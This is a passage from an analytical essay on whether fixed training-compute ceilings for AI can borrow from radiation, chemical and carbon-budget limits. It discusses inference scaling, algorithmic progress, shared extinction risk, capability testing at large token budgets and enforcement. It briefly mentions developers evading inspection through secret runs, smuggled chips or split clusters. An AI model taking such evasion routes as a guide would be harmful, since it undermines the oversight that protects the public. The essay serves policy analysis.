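| 10 times | 5 × 10²⁴ | gpt-oss-120B |
| 100 times | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | GPT-4 |
| 10,000 times | 6 × 10²⁶ | Grok 4 |

The exponent could be anywhere from 0.5 to 1, which would put the last row between 10²⁶ and 10²⁸ FLOP. Many methods also stop helping at some point, however much computation a user adds. In *More compute, more capability*, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that every model stopped improving on a medical test within its usual budget.

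*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) points out that the compute thresholds governments have adopted so far attach no duties to inference. Ansari rated twenty ways to monitor or restrict inference. Fifteen rely on technology already in commercial use, but none would be adequate against a technically capable state that runs the model itself. Ord suggests a lower training threshold for models trained to make good use of long inference, though this would be more complicated and leave fewer clear lines.

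Governments could respond by lowering the ceiling on a schedule. This would offset steady algorithmic progress if they knew its rate, but estimates range from about threefold to sixtyfold a year. A ceiling might itself slow these gains by keeping training runs small. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* estimates that better algorithms improved the efficiency of small training runs by a factor of less than 100 between 2012 and 2023, compared with an earlier estimate of 22,000 overall. That is about 1.5 times a year instead of 2.5. But its experiments used runs far smaller than 10²⁴ FLOP, and the estimate leaves out better data and post-training.

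Scheduled limits may also need to rise. Heim and Koessler (2024) note in *Training Compute Thresholds* that regulators should raise a threshold if models above it turn out to pose little risk, and that the danger also depends on how well society can withstand attacks.

The other reply is to restrict research into better methods, which a ceiling on training runs would not do by itself. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 innovations used in two leading models and finds that researchers could have developed half of them with no more computation than GPT-2 took to train, or on only eight H100 chips. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) also concludes that models would keep improving even if the world's total computation stopped growing. Governments would therefore have to monitor researchers as well as chips. In *The Closing Window*,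 Barnett suggests interviewing researchers regularly about their work, but warns that restrictions on people will achieve much less once AI systems can do the research.

A changing unit causes the most problems for fixed limits like those for chemicals and radiation. The carbon budget is still useful as a procedure because scientists recalculate it every year. Their task is easier than updating a compute limit, though, because the warming caused by a tonne of CO2 hardly depends on when it is emitted.

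### One shared harm

ICRP could tolerate an average yearly risk of death of 1 in 20,000 because each worker faced the risk separately. Among 100,000 workers, about five would die each year, and the others lived to benefit from the industry. A 1 in 1,000 chance of human extinction also averages out to about 8.3 million deaths in a population of 8.3 billion, but the actual number would be either zero or 8.3 billion.

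The risks also add up differently. Hiring another radiation worker does not endanger those already employed, whereas every new training run may endanger everyone again. If 30 runs each carried an independent 0.1% chance of catastrophe, the chance that at least one would cause it is

1 − 0.999³⁰ = 3%.

The runs would not be fully independent, because one safe run is some evidence that similar ones are safe. Still, a ceiling on the size of each run does not limit the total risk, just as a limit on each car's exhaust does not limit the total exhaust from all cars. Keeping the total risk at 0.1% would require limiting the risk to about 0.003% per run or allowing fewer runs.

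Regulators already set limits for rare disasters that strike many people at once, such as the loss of an aircraft, by requiring much lower probabilities. Regulators could in principle do the same for AI, but nobody has records for human extinction comparable to the failure records that aircraft engineers have for components and earlier designs. Even the worst crash also leaves people alive to investigate it, which extinction would not.

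ICRP's comparison with safe industries and the FDA's one-in-a-million risk level are weakened most as precedents, though both can still guide policy on fraud and other AI harms that affect victims separately. The climate targets and planetary boundaries are less affected, because everyone also shares one climate and nobody can average the loss of an ice sheet over many planets. The comparison is closest for tipping points, since most other climate damage worsens gradually and governments can see some of it before the rest arrives.

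### Learning from harm

Earlier regulators learned from people who had already been harmed. ICRP lowered its limits as deaths accumulated among the atomic bomb survivors, and OSHA justified its benzene limit partly with evidence from workers who had died. Regulators could not correct a compute ceiling after a catastrophe that killed everyone, and a correction after a smaller one might come too late if people had already copied the model that caused it.

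Barnett doubts that governments would recognise the last moment to act, because nobody knows how to measure whether a model could start a dangerous chain of AI research. Barnett considers the development of a catastrophically dangerous model almost impossible to reverse, whereas governments could recover from a failure of chip monitoring.

Smaller incidents can provide some of the missing evidence. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face killed no one but showed what AI agents could do. Developers can also test models for dangerous abilities before releasing them, much as toxicologists test a chemical on rats before people consume it.

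Stopping such tests too early can make a model look safer, just as using too few animals in a study can give a chemical a higher NOAEL. In AISI's tests of narrow hacking tasks, the best models could reliably complete tasks that take a skilled person about two hours when they were limited to 2.5 million tokens per task. With 50 million tokens, they could reliably complete tasks that take about 14 hours. In one simulated attack, which would take an expert roughly 20 hours, no model finished until AISI allowed at least 30 million tokens. The error from stopping early also grows over time, because newer models gain more from extra tokens.

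Toxicologists test at doses well above the expected exposure, and AI testers can do the same by giving a model far more computation than most users would pay for, then checking whether a dangerous ability appears. AISI now tests at several budgets for this reason. As tokens get cheaper, more users will be able to afford the larger budgets, so the tests also give some warning of what users will soon be able to do.

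Results from small models are less reliable guides to large ones. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* reports that early versions of GPT-3 scored almost zero at arithmetic until performance jumped at about 2 × 10²² FLOP. Some researchers attribute such jumps to all-or-nothing scoring, which gives no credit for a nearly correct answer. Even if they are right, a nearly correct answer does no harm in many dangerous tasks, so the danger could appear just as suddenly.

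This difficulty weakens the radiation precedent most. The rule for food additives does not depend on later deaths, because a company must supply test results before it sells an additive. Climate policy is in between, since governments agreed on 2°C before the world had warmed that much, but scientists could observe the effects of the first degree.

### A proxy that developers have reason to weaken

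Radiation causes cancer directly, whereas computation harms people only if it produces a capability that someone misuses or nobody can control. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes the computer scientist Sara Hooker, who calls the relationship between compute and risk "highly uncertain and rapidly changing".

A small model may be more dangerous than a large one. MegaSyn, a program for designing medicines, generated tens of thousands of candidate poisons, including known chemical agents, in under six hours after researchers set it to search for toxic molecules. Specialised models such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, need very little computation compared with leading language models. The 2023 American executive order on AI allowed for this by setting its reporting threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences at 10²³ FLOP, a thousandth of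 the general threshold. The same problem can arise after pre-training, because fine-tuning a model for a new purpose typically takes less than 1% as much computation.

Earlier regulators also used proxies. Asbestos researchers counted all the dust in the air, and radiologists measured reddened skin. But nobody profited from making each particle of dust more harmful, whereas AI companies profit from getting more capability out of each FLOP. A ceiling would give them another reason to do so, and over time this would weaken the relationship between compute and capability that justified the ceiling.

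Heim and Koessler think Hooker's criticism overlooks how regulators use compute thresholds, which is to select models for a closer look, and that a crude measure is good enough for this. They advise against letting compute alone determine which precautions a developer must ultimately take, as a permanent ceiling would. But they would accept compute-based precautions if regulators could lift those that proved unnecessary. By that reasoning, a ceiling is easier to defend as a temporary default, with exemptions for training runs that pass further checks.

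Dose limits are a poor precedent for compute limits because a regulator can treat a dose as the cause of the harm. The carbon budget derived from the 2°C target is a better model, since it limits emissions in order to limit warming, and scientists keep checking how closely the two are linked. However, that link has a physical explanation, and no oil company can raise the warming caused by a tonne of CO2, whereas AI developers can find ways to get more capability from the same amount of compute.

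### No natural level for comparison

ICRP compared its public limit with natural radiation, the German council compared future warming with the Eemian, and the planetary boundaries group used the Holocene as its baseline. Training compute has no equivalent baseline, because no natural process trains AI models and people have not lived with them for long.

The largest training run so far could stand in for a natural level, since the world has at least lived with the resulting model for a while. But the size of the largest run grows quickly. Grok 4 took about 25 times as much computation as GPT-4, which OpenAI had released two years earlier. By contrast, people had received roughly the same natural radiation for thousands of generations before ICRP used it as a guide.

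Human ability is a more promising reference, though for limits on capability rather than FLOP. AISI already describes tasks by how long a skilled person would need to do them, and police forces and banks have long defended against skilled people, though they have less experience with a great many at once. Ord cites an estimate by Anthropic's Dario Amodei that the chips used to train a leading model can run millions of copies of it. If each copy needs 100 times as much inference to reach expert level, the same chips can still run tens of thousands. A limit based on one expert's ability would therefore miss much of the danger.

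The lack of a natural level for compute matters less than it first appears, because natural levels never proved that a limit was safe. Toxicologists divide a NOAEL by 100 without using a natural level, and ICRP set its limit for workers without one. The arguments for 2°C and for the public radiation limit relied on natural levels much more.

### When one breach may be enough

If a worker receives 51 mSv in a year instead of 50, the extra risk of fatal cancer is

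0.001 × 0.04 = 0.00004, or 4 in 100,000.

If a country emits a billion tonnes of CO2 more than it promised, the world warms by about 0.00045°C. The harm from breaking these limits is roughly proportional to the excess, so a limit achieves most of its purpose if most parties obey it. Under a compute ceiling, one secret training run could produce the model that the ceiling was meant to prevent, even if every other developer complied.

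Barnett argues that inspectors could know the location of 99% of chips and still fail if the remaining 1% are enough for a dangerous training run. Smugglers move chips without leaving formal records, and governments may refuse to open military data centres to inspectors. Developers could also spread one run across many small clusters, each within the rules.

Detection is easier because most computing power is in a few large data centres and only a few factories make advanced chips. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspection of nuclear sites despite deep distrust. Barnett thinks leaders would not accept similar inspection today, but might if they feared a race to catastrophe.

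The toxicologist's safety margin can also give inspectors time to find a violation, a role it never had for chemicals. Suppose the ceiling is 10²⁴ FLOP and danger begins at 10²⁶. By MIRI's figures, a secret cluster of 1,600 H100 chips would pass the ceiling in about a week but would need two years to reach the dangerous level, and inspectors could find it in that time. The hundredfold margin also makes a slight breach about as harmless as an extra millisievert of radiation. If training methods improve threefold a year, the margin disappears in just over four years, and if they improve tenfold a year, it disappears in two.

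The success of a compute ceiling may depend on whichever state complies least. Carbon budgets and ALARA are of little help with this problem, because both assume that each party's reductions lower the total harm. Climate negotiators would face the same difficulty only if one country could push the world past a tipping point by itself.
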